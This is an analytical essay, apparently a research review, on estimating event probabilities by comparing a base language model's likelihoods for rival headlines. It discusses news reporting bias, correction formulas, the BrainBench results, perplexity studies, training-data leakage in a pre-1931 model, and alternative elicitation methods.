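Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

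No single correction for "violent deaths" could work for both, since their ratios differ by a factor of more than 400. Coverage also depends on location. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in US media.

Economic news comes closer to pairing opposite outcomes, because jobs can be either created or lost. Heinz and Swinnen (2013), in *Media Bias in Economic News*, reviewed every article in the German newspaper *Die Welt* on companies creating or cutting jobs between December 2000 and September 2008. More than ten times as many articles reported cuts as reported new jobs. Per job, cuts received more than 20 times as much coverage.

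These figures allow a rough correction. Suppose the two ratios are exactly 10 and 20, and a model has learned the newspaper's reporting pattern perfectly. The model's odds for a report of job cuts against a report of job creation are 10 to 1, which implies a 91% probability of cuts. But each lost job produces 20 times as much coverage as each new one, so the ratio of jobs lost to jobs created is 10/20, or 1 to 2. Losses therefore made up 33% of the jobs in the news, and the uncorrected 91% is too high by 58 percentage points.

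The corrected figure is sensitive to its two inputs, which are both lower bounds. It would be 42% with ratios of 15 and 21, and 29% with ratios of 10 and 25. It is also a share of jobs rather than announcements, and one large layoff may involve as many jobs as fifty small expansions. A forecaster who wants to know whether a company's next announcement will be about cuts needs a count of announcements.

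Other evidence on economic news is mixed. *Negative economic news gets more coverage in newspapers than positive news* (2020) reports that Alyt Damstra found far more coverage of negative developments in 127,120 economic articles from eight newspapers. *Bad News, Good News* (Gambetti, Maffei-Faccioli and Zoi, 2023) counted articles about US unemployment in three newspapers between 1980 and 2019. High or rising unemployment was reported in 35,933 articles and low or falling unemployment in 22,317, so 62% of the total was bad news. However, bad shocks also raised unemployment by more, and for longer, than good shocks lowered it. After adjusting for this, the paper found that the newspapers responded about equally to good and bad shocks.

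One possible reason for the difference from *Die Welt* is that the US government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so journalists have a figure to report whether it rises or falls, whereas companies can create jobs without announcing it.

Even when news coverage is proportional to the size of a change, it can mislead a forecaster who only wants to know the direction. Suppose unemployment rises in half of all months and falls in the other half, but the average rise is twice as large as the average fall and gets twice as many articles. A forecaster who estimated the chance of a rise from the share of headlines reporting one would get 67% instead of 50%.

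### Drama, silence and speculation

When both outcomes get some coverage, drama changes the odds by a factor that a forecaster can try to estimate, such as the factor of 20 for *Die Welt*. The effect is harder to correct when one outcome goes unreported, because there may be almost no articles to count.

Suppose manufacturers release 1,000 phone models and recall 20 of them. Newspapers print 50 articles about each recall, and only five articles in total announce that a phone will not need one. The odds of a recall article against a no-recall article are 1,000 to 5, which implies a 99.5% probability of recall, when the true figure is 2%. Correcting this means dividing the odds by 9,800, but the divisor would be 4,900 if there had been ten no-recall articles instead of five.

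Those five articles also wouldn't be about typical phones. A newspaper has a reason to print "no recall" only if readers expected a recall, perhaps after reports of fires. Gordon and Van Durme describe a similar pattern in ordinary sentences: "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is worth writing because dropped glasses often break. A report of a non-event is therefore evidence that the event was fairly likely. Models may also process such reports badly. When Shwartz and Choi added such sentences to a test of causes and effects, accuracy usually fell because the models gave too little weight to the "not".

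Speculation distorts a forecast before there is any result to report. Journalists may write much more about the possibility that a city will fall than about the possibility that it will hold. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) measured how such coverage affects forecasts about the war in Ukraine in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, using 65 Polymarket questions about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date. Only three of the questions resolved "yes".

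Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini estimated the probability of Russian capture, first with little more than current market prices and then with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments. The added material raised the average forecast from 2.0 to 3.4 percentage points above the market price, which was itself 3.5 points too high compared with what happened. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias in all three models.

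When the English material raised a model's forecast of capture, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, was wrong about as often, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the text. The error rate may overstate the bias, because 62 of the 65 questions resolved "no" and the market started too high. Prices must therefore have tended to fall, and even random increases would have been wrong more than half the time. The shift in the average forecast is better evidence of bias, but it is small. By the researchers' measure, directional bias made up only 2% to 9% of the models' total error.

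All four models were post-trained and stated their probabilities in text, so the study doesn't measure headline odds. Still, a base model is trained on years of similar coverage, and a forecaster may add more of it to the prompt above the headlines. But leaving all coverage out of the prompt would lose information. In Gambetti and colleagues' data, the balance of bad and good news tended to change direction before the unemployment rate did. On Khandoga and colleagues' 46 questions about diplomacy, the English material didn't hurt the forecasts.

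### Events that newspapers report either way

This table lists events from most to least suited to the method. The order is inferred from the evidence above, since no study appears to have ranked events by how much reporting bias would affect a headline forecast.

| Event | What newspapers print | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| National elections, scheduled rate decisions, major court rulings, professional matches | The result, whatever it is | Surprises get more articles, and "wins" is more common than "loses" |
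| Monthly statistics such as unemployment | Most results | Large changes get more articles |
| Companies hiring or cutting jobs | Mostly cuts | Quiet hiring leaves little trace |
| Captures and agreements with a deadline | The event if it happens, and speculation beforehand | The deadline may pass without a report |
| Crimes and disasters | Dramatic cases, especially in places readers care about | Uneventful days leave no report |
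| Wars that might start, products that might fail | The event if it happens | Reports of non-events appear mainly after a scare |

Within each row, prominent events are more likely to be reported. Newspapers report every presidential election but not every parish council election, and they may mention a minor court case only if the ruling is unusual.

### What the remedies leave uncorrected

The easiest remedy is to use the method only for events in the first row. This mostly avoids the problem of outcomes going unreported, but dramatic outcomes still get more coverage. Suppose a favorite has an 80% chance of winning an election, and an upset would get three times as many articles. The favorite's true odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 3 when measured by headlines, which implies a 57% chance of winning. The restriction also rules out many of the events people most want to forecast, including wars.

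A forecaster can reduce the effect of drama by prompting the model with the start of a text that has to state every result, like the bank's minutes. A page listing the day's football scores gives an upset one line, like any other result. This could also work for some non-events, because a prediction market's record of closed questions gives a "no" as much space as a "yes". The experiment on typical colors suggests that the right frame can bring out knowledge that ordinary phrasing does not, at least in large models.

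Such a list of results removes only the bias that comes from how many articles each outcome gets. If earlier coverage has led the model to assign a high probability to a city falling, that probability may also be high when the model completes the list. These lists may also be rare in the training data, which would make the model's probabilities less reliable. People also choose which questions to put on a prediction market, so a record of closed questions covers events that somebody already thought might happen.

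The remaining option is to fit a correction to past events whose outcomes are public. If *L* is the log-odds between two headlines, the forecaster estimates two numbers, *a* and *b*, so that

corrected log-odds = *a* + *b* × *L*

matches the outcomes as closely as possible. The number *a* removes a constant bias, and *b* makes forecasts more or less extreme. For *Die Welt*, *b* would be 1 and *a* would be −ln 20, or −3.0. Headline odds of 10 to 1 have a log of 2.3, which the correction changes to −0.7, or 33%, as before.

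This kind of correction works only if the bias follows a pattern. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites earlier work that found such a pattern in image labels. The news studies suggest that a correction may carry over from one newspaper to another in the same country. Heinz and Swinnen found similar effects in other leading German papers, Gambetti and colleagues found consistent coverage across their three US papers, and Our World in Data found that the *New York Times* and Fox News gave most causes of death similar shares of coverage.

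A correction is much less likely to carry over between subjects or places. If job cuts in another country got only 5 times as much coverage per job, headline odds of 10 to 1 would correspond to true odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, but the German correction would still give 33%. Fitting *a* and *b* to several subjects at once doesn't solve this, because the correction keeps events in the same order as long as *b* is positive. If the headline odds are higher for terrorism than for a much more common event, the corrected odds will be too.

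The correction probably also has to be fitted separately for each model. *OptimismBench* (2026) asked 16 models for probabilities and found that 14 leaned towards good outcomes and two towards bad ones. Differences between models explained 35% of the variation in this bias, while the subject area explained 4%. When the prompt stated the correct probability, the bias disappeared. The models stated these probabilities in writing, and base-model likelihoods may behave differently.

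Fitting a separate correction for each subject and model quickly uses up the available events, especially rare ones. With three "yes" results out of 65, as in the Ukraine questions, chance alone leaves the true odds uncertain by a factor of about three in either direction.

The past events also have to come from a source without the same bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that questions written from news articles are biased towards things that happened. Some researchers add altered versions of the questions that resolve the other way, but the paper calls this an incomplete fix. Suppose 2% of phones are recalled, but a forecaster finds phones for the test set in the news and 40% of those were recalled. The fitted correction will then move forecasts towards an average of 40%. Shwartz and Choi had a similar problem when they trained models on colors mentioned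 in Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from about 50% to almost 70%, but the sentences they used as the truth included "blue cat". A forecaster would do better to start from a complete list, such as a court's calendar or every phone released in a given year, and then look up what happened to each entry.

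## Tests on results and events the model had not read about

No published study appears to have tested the headline method directly, by comparing a base model's odds with what happened after its training cutoff. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes a related system that uses current trends in a given topic, such as the car industry, to write a title, description and time frame for a possible event. A second component estimates the event's probability, and a third checks whether it happened. The system made its forecasts in February 2024 and checked them in October 2024, so later news could not leak into them. But it estimates the probability of one event at a time, whereas the headline method compares rival reports under the same dateline.

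The closest evidence comes from science, where researchers have used almost the same calculation to predict the results of experiments.

### How BrainBench works

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built a test called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. An abstract usually summarizes a paper's background, method and results, in that order. For each test case, a neuroscientist or GPT-4 kept the background and method but changed the results, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or by swapping the roles of two brain regions. The altered abstract had to be wrong but still coherent, so reversing one finding sometimes meant changing several words. Neuroscientists wrote 200 cases, and GPT-4 wrote another 100.

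Each model scored the two versions separately, after a short prompt that introduced the text as an abstract from a neuroscience publication. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's prediction.

This is very similar to scoring an outcome pair. The background and method take the place of the dateline and any news below it, and the two sets of results take the place of the headlines. Perplexity averages over tokens, but the two versions are usually about the same length, so the version with the lower perplexity nearly always has the higher likelihood.

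### Models against experts

On the 200 cases written by neuroscientists, 15 models averaged 81.4% correct. The 171 human experts, who had about ten years of research experience on average, got 63.4%. Guessing would score 50%. When Luo and colleagues counted only the answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for each case, the experts' score rose to 66.2%.

Models with 7 billion parameters, such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, did about as well as larger ones, and base models did better than their own chat versions by roughly 2 to 4 percentage points. Both results are encouraging for a forecaster who has to use small base models. Luo and colleagues suspect that training a model for conversation interferes with this kind of inference.

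The models' accuracy also depended on the rest of the abstract. It fell sharply when they scored only the sentences that contained the altered results. It also fell when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so general neuroscience text could not replace the details of the study. A headline with only a dateline above it is more like the isolated sentences than the full abstract. If the same pattern holds for news, adding relevant reports above the headlines should make forecasts much better, even though those reports might favor one outcome.

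Luo and colleagues further trained Mistral 7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which improved its performance by 3%.

### Why an abstract may be easier to predict than the news

Researchers wrote the background section of each abstract after they knew the result. Their choice of which earlier findings to mention and which question to emphasize may hint at the answer. The experts saw the same hints, so the comparison with the models is fair, but the models' score of 81.4% may be higher than a model would get from a research plan written before the experiment. News reports written before an election don't contain this kind of hindsight.

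The facts needed to predict a neuroscience result may also be older than those needed to predict an election. A neuroscience result often depends on how the brain works, which a model can learn from decades of papers, whereas an election in 2027 depends on candidates and events that may be missing from the training data. Luo and colleagues expect the approach to work better in some fields than in others, and doubt that it would help as much in mathematics, which relies on logical deduction.

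A model might also recognize the editing instead of predicting the result. The instructions for GPT-4 list mistakes it had made in earlier attempts, including changes that contradicted the abstract's conclusion. Human experts and GPT-4 checked the finished cases. The test on isolated sentences suggests that clumsy wording doesn't explain most of the models' success, because they could have spotted it without the rest of the abstract. The test can't rule out that they noticed contradictions between altered and unaltered sentences, because an isolated sentence has no other sentence to contradict. A forecaster can avoid this problem by writing both headlines from scratch.

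BrainBench also includes only results that journals published, which creates a form of reporting bias. Suppose half of all trials of some treatment find an effect, and journals publish 90% of those trials but only 30% of the rest. A model that always preferred the positive version would then score 75% on the published results, even though it couldn't tell which trials would succeed. No one has measured how much of the 81.4% comes from preferences like this one.

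### Whether the models had read the abstracts

If the abstracts were in the training data, a model could choose the right version from memory. Luo and colleagues checked for this by comparing each text's perplexity with how well zlib, a file-compression program, could shrink it. A text that zlib compresses badly but a language model predicts easily was probably in the model's training data. The Gettysburg Address, which appears on many web pages, showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't.

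The compression check can't reliably show whether a model has read a particular paper. For some of the models, including Galactica, the researchers knew which articles were in the training data, and the measure gave heavily overlapping results for articles those models had read and articles they hadn't. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store papers they have seen once as general patterns instead of memorizing them.

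Two other checks don't depend on this measure. Early versions of a paper often circulate before publication, so if the models had seen test abstracts in training, they should have done better on those from January 2023 than on those from October. Luo and colleagues found no such trend. They also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and everything in BrainBench, and it beat the experts. This is the best evidence that the results reflect prediction, because the researchers controlled all of the model's training data.

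### Why the perplexity gap isn't a probability

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models were more accurate when the two perplexities were further apart. For each model, they ranked the cases by this gap, divided them into 20 equal groups and calculated the accuracy in each group. Accuracy rose with the gap for every model.

They call this calibration, but it is weaker than the calibration a forecaster needs. Suppose a model's odds imply 99% confidence in its least certain predictions and 99.99% in its most certain ones, but it gets only 60% of the first group and 95% of the second right. Its confidence rises with its accuracy, as in BrainBench, but a forecaster who took the probabilities literally would be far too confident.

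The same gap between two perplexities can correspond to different odds, because the odds depend on the ratio of the perplexities and on the length of the text. If both texts have *n* tokens, the odds are (PPL₂ / PPL₁)ⁿ, where PPL₁ is the perplexity of the more likely text. This table uses invented pairs of perplexities, each with a gap of 0.1.

| Perplexities | Tokens in each text | Odds | Implied probability |
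|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 and 10.1 | 250 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 20.0 and 20.1 | 250 | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |
| 10.0 and 10.1 | 500 | 145 to 1 | 99.3% |

Converting the gaps into odds would therefore change the ranking of some cases, and it might also give implausible probabilities. For example, perplexities of 10 and 11 over 250 tokens give odds of about 22 billion to one, which is far too extreme for models that choose the wrong abstract nearly one time in five.

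A forecaster can instead use past cases to estimate how often the model is right at each size of gap. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to combining the choices of models and people in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*. They used logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the correction for reporting bias in the previous section. Each choice was weighted by confidence, and a model's confidence was the size of its perplexity gap.

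They tested this on the 100 cases written by GPT-4, with three chat versions of Llama 2. Adding a human expert improved every team of models, and a model paired with a person did better than a model paired with another model. When the researchers gave every choice the same confidence, accuracy fell and teams with a person no longer reliably beat teams without one, so the size of the gap contained useful information beyond which abstract the model preferred. But they measured accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the regression's probabilities were calibrated. All three models were also post-trained.

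Adding people's judgments to models' predictions helps because people and models make different mistakes. In the original BrainBench study, the correlation in which cases were difficult averaged 0.75 between two models, compared with 0.15 between a model and the experts. Averaging the headline odds from several base models may therefore remove less error than a forecaster would hope.

### The same test on papers from 2026

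BrainBench used models from 2023 or earlier. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated its method with newer models in *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*. They collected 100 abstracts published between 1 March and 8 June 2026, used the language model GLM-5.1 to alter the findings, and revised the changes by hand. They excluded 16 abstracts because the altered version was too easy to recognize, leaving 84 pairs of original and altered abstracts.

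Thirty experts, who each judged about ten of the pairs, got about 77% right. The small version of Google's Gemma 4 got about 81%. Ministral 3, with 8 billion parameters, and BioWater, a version of it that Xu and colleagues trained further on wastewater research, scored between 88% and 92%. With 84 pairs, chance alone makes each model's score uncertain by about seven or eight percentage points either way, so Gemma's lead over the experts could easily be luck, but the lead of the other two models probably isn't.

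Xu and colleagues call their models base models, but the models also had to answer open-ended prompts in other parts of the study, which suggests that most or all of them were post-trained. The study is therefore better evidence on whether likelihoods can predict new results than on whether base models do it better.

They also dropped two models, Granite 4.1 and Qwen3.5 9B, because their perplexities were abnormally high. The cause isn't clear. A forecaster should check for similar faults before trusting any odds, since badly formatted text or a software error could distort both likelihoods and still produce a ratio that looks reasonable.

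Luo and colleagues describe the task as forecasting, whereas Xu and colleagues use it to measure comprehension and test forward-looking ability by having the models propose hypotheses.

### Scoring text in a different order

The likelihood of a text shouldn't depend on the order in which a model processes it. In an invented example, a model that works forwards gives "Bank" a probability of 0.05 as the first word of a two-word headline and "cuts" a probability of 0.04 as the word after it. The headline's probability is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. A model that works backwards might give "cuts" a probability of 0.01 as the last word and "Bank" a probability of 0.2 as the word before it, which also gives 0.002. If the two models' results differ, at least one of them has assigned the text an incorrect probability.

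Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained some versions of GPT-2 on twenty years of neuroscience papers and others on the same text with its characters in reverse order. The reversed models had higher perplexities on new papers and on the BrainBench abstracts, but they chose the correct abstract slightly more often, a difference well within chance. The largest models beat the human experts with either kind of training text.

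A model can therefore assign lower likelihoods to text in general and still compare two results just as accurately. This supports using the ratio of the likelihoods within a pair and ignoring how low they are, though the study tested only three sizes of model and could have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, found errors in how the earlier study compared perplexities. The earlier study left out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, a forward model never scores the first token and a backward model never scores the last, so the two models score slightly different texts. The earlier study also tokenized the reversed text differently.

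The 2025 study proves that perplexity should be the same for any order of tokens, using the same multiplication as in the example above. It then corrects the errors and trains 27 new GPT-2 models, three of each size for each token order (forward, backward and scrambled). On 9,413 sequences of new text, the forward and backward models' perplexities correlated above 0.99, but the forward models' were consistently a little lower. This difference, relative to how much it varied between texts, more than tripled from the smallest models to the largest. The scrambled models had much higher perplexities.

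On BrainBench, the forward and backward models again performed about equally well. The scrambled models couldn't be tested on it because they had learned an order that only worked for texts of a fixed length.

The study traces the disagreements to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. Forward and backward models gave extra weight to nearby tokens and to those furthest away. The study suggests this is why language models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long text. Changing the order of five news stories placed above a headline might therefore change the odds. Trying several orders would show how much this matters for a particular forecast.

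Agreement between orders wouldn't show that a forecast is right, since two models trained on the same newspapers would share the same reporting bias.

### Perplexity and surprising research

A likelihood is harder to interpret without an alternative text to compare it with. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, tested whether papers that were improbable under a model also surprised scientists. They calculated the perplexity of more than two million abstracts dated after the training cutoffs of five open models.

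The table gives average perplexities for Meta's Llama 3 8B. A panel of scientists nominated the papers in the first and last rows.

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unsurprising, according to the panel | 9.14 |
| About 1.6 million ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s ten breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| 327 retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News*' "Fascinating Findings" of 2024 | 12.19 |
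| Papers cited in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Surprising, according to the panel | 13.20 |

One would expect these differences if a model had learned which findings scientists consider normal. Retracted papers had about as high a perplexity as celebrated discoveries, so high perplexity seems to identify unusual papers without showing whether their claims are true.

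Some of the relationships are also very weak. The correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average rating was as low as 0.03 for at least one model, which means perplexity explained about a thousandth of the variation in ratings. In the arts and humanities, some patterns reversed, and papers with high perplexity appeared less often in prestigious journals. The same score can therefore mean different things in different kinds of writing.

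Zhang and Evans tried to separate surprising ideas from unusual phrasing by gradually replacing words in the abstracts with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. Perplexity shifted by less than half its standard deviation across papers. They conclude that wording makes only a marginal difference.

That may be reasonable for comparing millions of papers, but the same shift would be large in an outcome pair. If perplexities average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations raises a perplexity from 10 to 11.2. This changes the likelihood of a 12-token headline by a factor of about 3.9, enough to turn a 50% forecast into 80%. The rephrasing check therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can ignore wording.

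### Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931

A model trained on old text can be tested on decades of later events, rather than the few years available for an ordinary base model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English text, including books, newspapers and patents.

Following the work that produced TLM-1, they measured how improbable descriptions of later events were under talkie. They took nearly 5,000 short event descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated talkie's surprisal for each in bits per byte. Each additional bit of surprisal halves the probability, and a byte normally stores one English letter. A 60-letter description at 1.5 bits per byte therefore has a total surprisal of 90 bits, or a probability of one in 2⁹⁰. Dividing by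 bytes makes descriptions of different lengths comparable.

Levine and colleagues grouped the events by decade. The average surprisal rose after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

This pattern may reflect other differences between the descriptions as well as how far ahead talkie can predict. Talkie's training data may cover a battle in 1916, while talkie has to predict one in 1956. Later descriptions also contain more names and words that didn't exist before 1931. A model could assign a low probability to the word "astronaut" without assigning a low probability to a government putting someone into space. The leveling off might mean that talkie's information about the future runs out after a few decades, or that the vocabulary of the descriptions stops becoming less familiar.

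Scoring an alternative outcome for each event would help to separate these explanations. The figures in this table are invented.

| Event | Surprisal of the real outcome | Surprisal of the alternative | Implied probability of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1935 | 80 bits | 82 bits | 80% |
| In 1965, if foresight is unchanged | 120 bits | 122 bits | 80% |
| In 1965, if foresight has disappeared | 120 bits | 120 bits | 50% |

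The surprisal of the real outcome rises from 80 to 120 bits in both cases, so only a comparison with the alternative's surprisal can show whether the model still assigns the more likely outcome a higher probability. If both descriptions used the same unfamiliar words, the surprisal added by those words would mostly cancel. Levine and colleagues didn't score alternatives. They call their test an early attempt and plan to develop better measures of how forecasts improve with model size and worsen over longer periods.

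Talkie is well suited to a paired test because it has a base version, its training data includes newspapers, and a forecaster could try it on many elections and other events with known results. Even a dateline from 1935 would fall after the model's training cutoff.

The main disadvantage is the poor quality of the text, which computers transcribed, with many errors, from scans of old pages. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie also did worse on standard benchmarks than a model of the same design trained on modern web pages. A poor forecast from talkie might therefore be weak evidence of what a better model could do. In April 2026, the team was training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, and hoped to release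 it that summer.

### How leaked text can look like foresight

The US presidential election of 1932 may be a poor test for talkie, because the model's training data contains some text from after its cutoff. When someone asked who was president in 1936, its answer included Franklin Roosevelt's name, 1933 as the start of his presidency, and laws from the New Deal, his economic program. The election would otherwise suit a first test. Roosevelt and Herbert Hoover were both well known before 1931, so a forecaster could compare "Roosevelt defeats Hoover" with "Hoover defeats Roosevelt" without introducing unfamiliar names.

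In their text, Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to an earlier version with 7 billion parameters, but in the caption to the example they name the 13-billion-parameter version. They say the larger version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If that version gave high odds to a Roosevelt victory, no one could tell from the odds alone whether it had predicted the result or been trained on text that reported it.

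Later text can get into the training data through documents with the wrong date, or through new introductions and footnotes in modern editions of old books. Levine and colleagues built a filter that looks for words and phrases from the wrong period, but it missed some. They also found that modern AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts into old documents. Current base models face similar risks, since a news page dated before the cutoff could contain a correction or update from months later.

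A small amount of leaked text can make a model that can't forecast look moderately accurate. Suppose a model has read the outcomes of 20 out of 100 events and can only guess at the other 80. It gets all 20 right and about 40 of the other 80, for an accuracy of 60%. It will probably be more confident about the outcomes it has read. Accuracy would then rise with confidence, as it did in BrainBench, so that pattern isn't evidence against leakage.

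Leakage is also hard to detect from the dates. Leaked text is likely to cover the period just after the cutoff better than later years, so accuracy would fall over time, but genuine forecasts also get worse further ahead. Luo and colleagues could check for a trend because their abstracts covered less than a year, over which the real difficulty of predicting neuroscience should hardly change. For talkie, with decades of events, either cause could produce the same trend.

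A forecaster could also include events that nobody can predict, such as the coin tosses before football matches. A model with no later information should get about half of these right. If it gets 70% of 200 tosses right, it has almost certainly read some of the results. A score near half would be weaker evidence that the model has read nothing later, because documents that mention Roosevelt's presidency seldom record who won a coin toss.

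## Comparison with other ways of getting a forecast from a model

Comparing two headlines is one of several ways to get a probability from a language model. This table sets it beside four alternatives.

| Method | What the forecaster reads from the model | Distortions it avoids | Distortions it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring two headlines | The likelihood of each text | Refusals, rounding | Choice of wording, reporting bias, doubt about the date |
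| Sampling future articles | The share of articles that report each outcome | Refusals, rounding, choice of wording | Reporting bias, doubt about the date |
| Weighting stated percentages | The probability of each figure the model might write | Most rounding, competing wordings | Over- or underconfidence |
| Inferring from related answers | Predicted vote shares or poll results | Some refusals | Errors in those answers and in the assumptions that link them to the event |
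| Asking a model that searches and reasons | A written percentage | Outdated information, competing wordings | Rounding, over- or underconfidence, slanted news coverage |

### Sampling future articles

A forecaster can avoid choosing a wording by having a base model write many articles under a future dateline and counting how many report each outcome.

The count only estimates the model's own probability. If a share *p* of the model's articles report a rate cut, the standard error from *n* samples is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.3, this is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 6.5 points with 50. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. Rare outcomes are harder to estimate precisely, since an outcome with a probability of 1% will turn up about ten times in 1,000 articles, give or take three.

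Taking more samples does not reduce reporting bias. In the newspaper example, about 650 of 1,000 sampled texts would report a decision, and 46% of those would report a cut, with a standard error of 2 points, although the true probability of a cut is 30%. Taking 10,000 samples would make the forecaster more certain of the 46% figure without bringing it closer to 30%.

Sampling shows how the model has interpreted the dateline. If many of the sampled articles read like fiction, or quote a minister who left office years earlier, the headline odds under the same dateline are also suspect.

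### Stories set in the future

The best-known experiment of this kind used assistant models. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data nominally ended in September 2021, on events of 2022. Research assistants ran each prompt 100 times. For the Oscars, a direct prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. A story prompt gave the same list and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner.

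| Award and winner | Asked directly | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor (Will Smith) | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture (*CODA*) | 2% | 18% |

Refusals exaggerate the gap. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 gave no prediction almost half the time and named several people in another 26% of trials. It named a single actor in only 26 trials, and in 19 of those (73%) it chose Smith. That is still below 97%, but much closer to it than the figure in the table. For Best Actress, leaving out the refusals raises Chastain's share from 13% to about 22%.

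GPT-3.5's stories were less accurate. Smith won in 80% of them, but in 83 of 100 trials J. K. Simmons won the award that actually went to Kotsur, and *CODA* never won.

The near-certainty of GPT-4's stories is hard to accept as a forecast because, as Pham and Cunningham point out, the awards that usually foreshadow the Oscars took place in early 2022, after the cutoff. Leakage may explain it, since GPT-4's training data includes a little later text. Pham and Cunningham checked for this by asking about the 2022 college basketball championship, lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. The models failed on all of them, which makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out. Alternatively, post-training may have made the samples more alike, in which case 100 identical answers don't mean a probability of 100%.

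They also asked both models for monthly inflation and unemployment figures. The models refused every direct request, so these tests compare only stories. In stories where an unnamed economist recited the figures to students, the inflation numbers were mostly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, GPT-4's unemployment figures followed the real decline closely, but its inflation figures varied widely. For October 2021, one month past the cutoff, the middle 90% ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. The range was about as wide for most later months, although a sensible forecast would be more precise about next month than next year.

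Stating in the prompt that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which was true, lowered the inflation forecasts and made them less accurate. The choice of narrator also changed the forecasts, and someone who didn't yet know the results couldn't have told which version to trust.

A larger test found the opposite. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 334 questions from Metaculus, along with summaries of recent news. One prompt asked for a probability, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened. The table gives the Brier scores of five models.

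| Model | Direct question | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script, and the exception, Qwen3-235B, improved by less than the margin of error. On another 130 questions, ten of the 12 did worse. The script made both Claude models tested very underconfident. Events they gave a 50% chance happened about 80% of the time.

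Lu's models seldom refused a direct question, which probably explains part of the disagreement with the Oscar results. Lu's prompt may also have made the forecasts worse by insisting that the two forecasters are never wrong. Without that instruction, some scripts had them sighing over a failed prediction. Lu's study covers far more questions and models, so it is the better guide to whether stories help, and it suggests they usually don't.

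Neither study used a base model, and both explicitly asked for fiction. An article written under a dateline at least looks like news, so these results don't show how accurate forecasts from a base model's sampled news articles would be.

### Weighting the percentages a model might write

An assistant that answers "70%" might have written "60%" or "80%" instead, and the probabilities of those tokens contain information that the single answer loses. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* describes a way to use it. If the model might write the figures P₁, P₂ and so on, with log-probabilities w₁, w₂ and so on, the forecast is their weighted average:

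forecast = Σ e^(wᵢ) × Pᵢ / Σ e^(wᵢ)

Suppose a model gives "70" a probability of 0.60, "60" a probability of 0.25, "80" a probability of 0.10 and "30" a probability of 0.05. The weighted average is 66.5%, which the model would hardly ever write. The weighted standard deviation is about 10 points, and the system uses this as the forecast's uncertainty.

Averaging the figures a model could write removes much of the rounding and the luck of which one it writes. The figures don't split the model's probability among equivalent wordings, as headlines do, because each stands for a different forecast. But if post-training has made all of them too high, the average will be too high as well.

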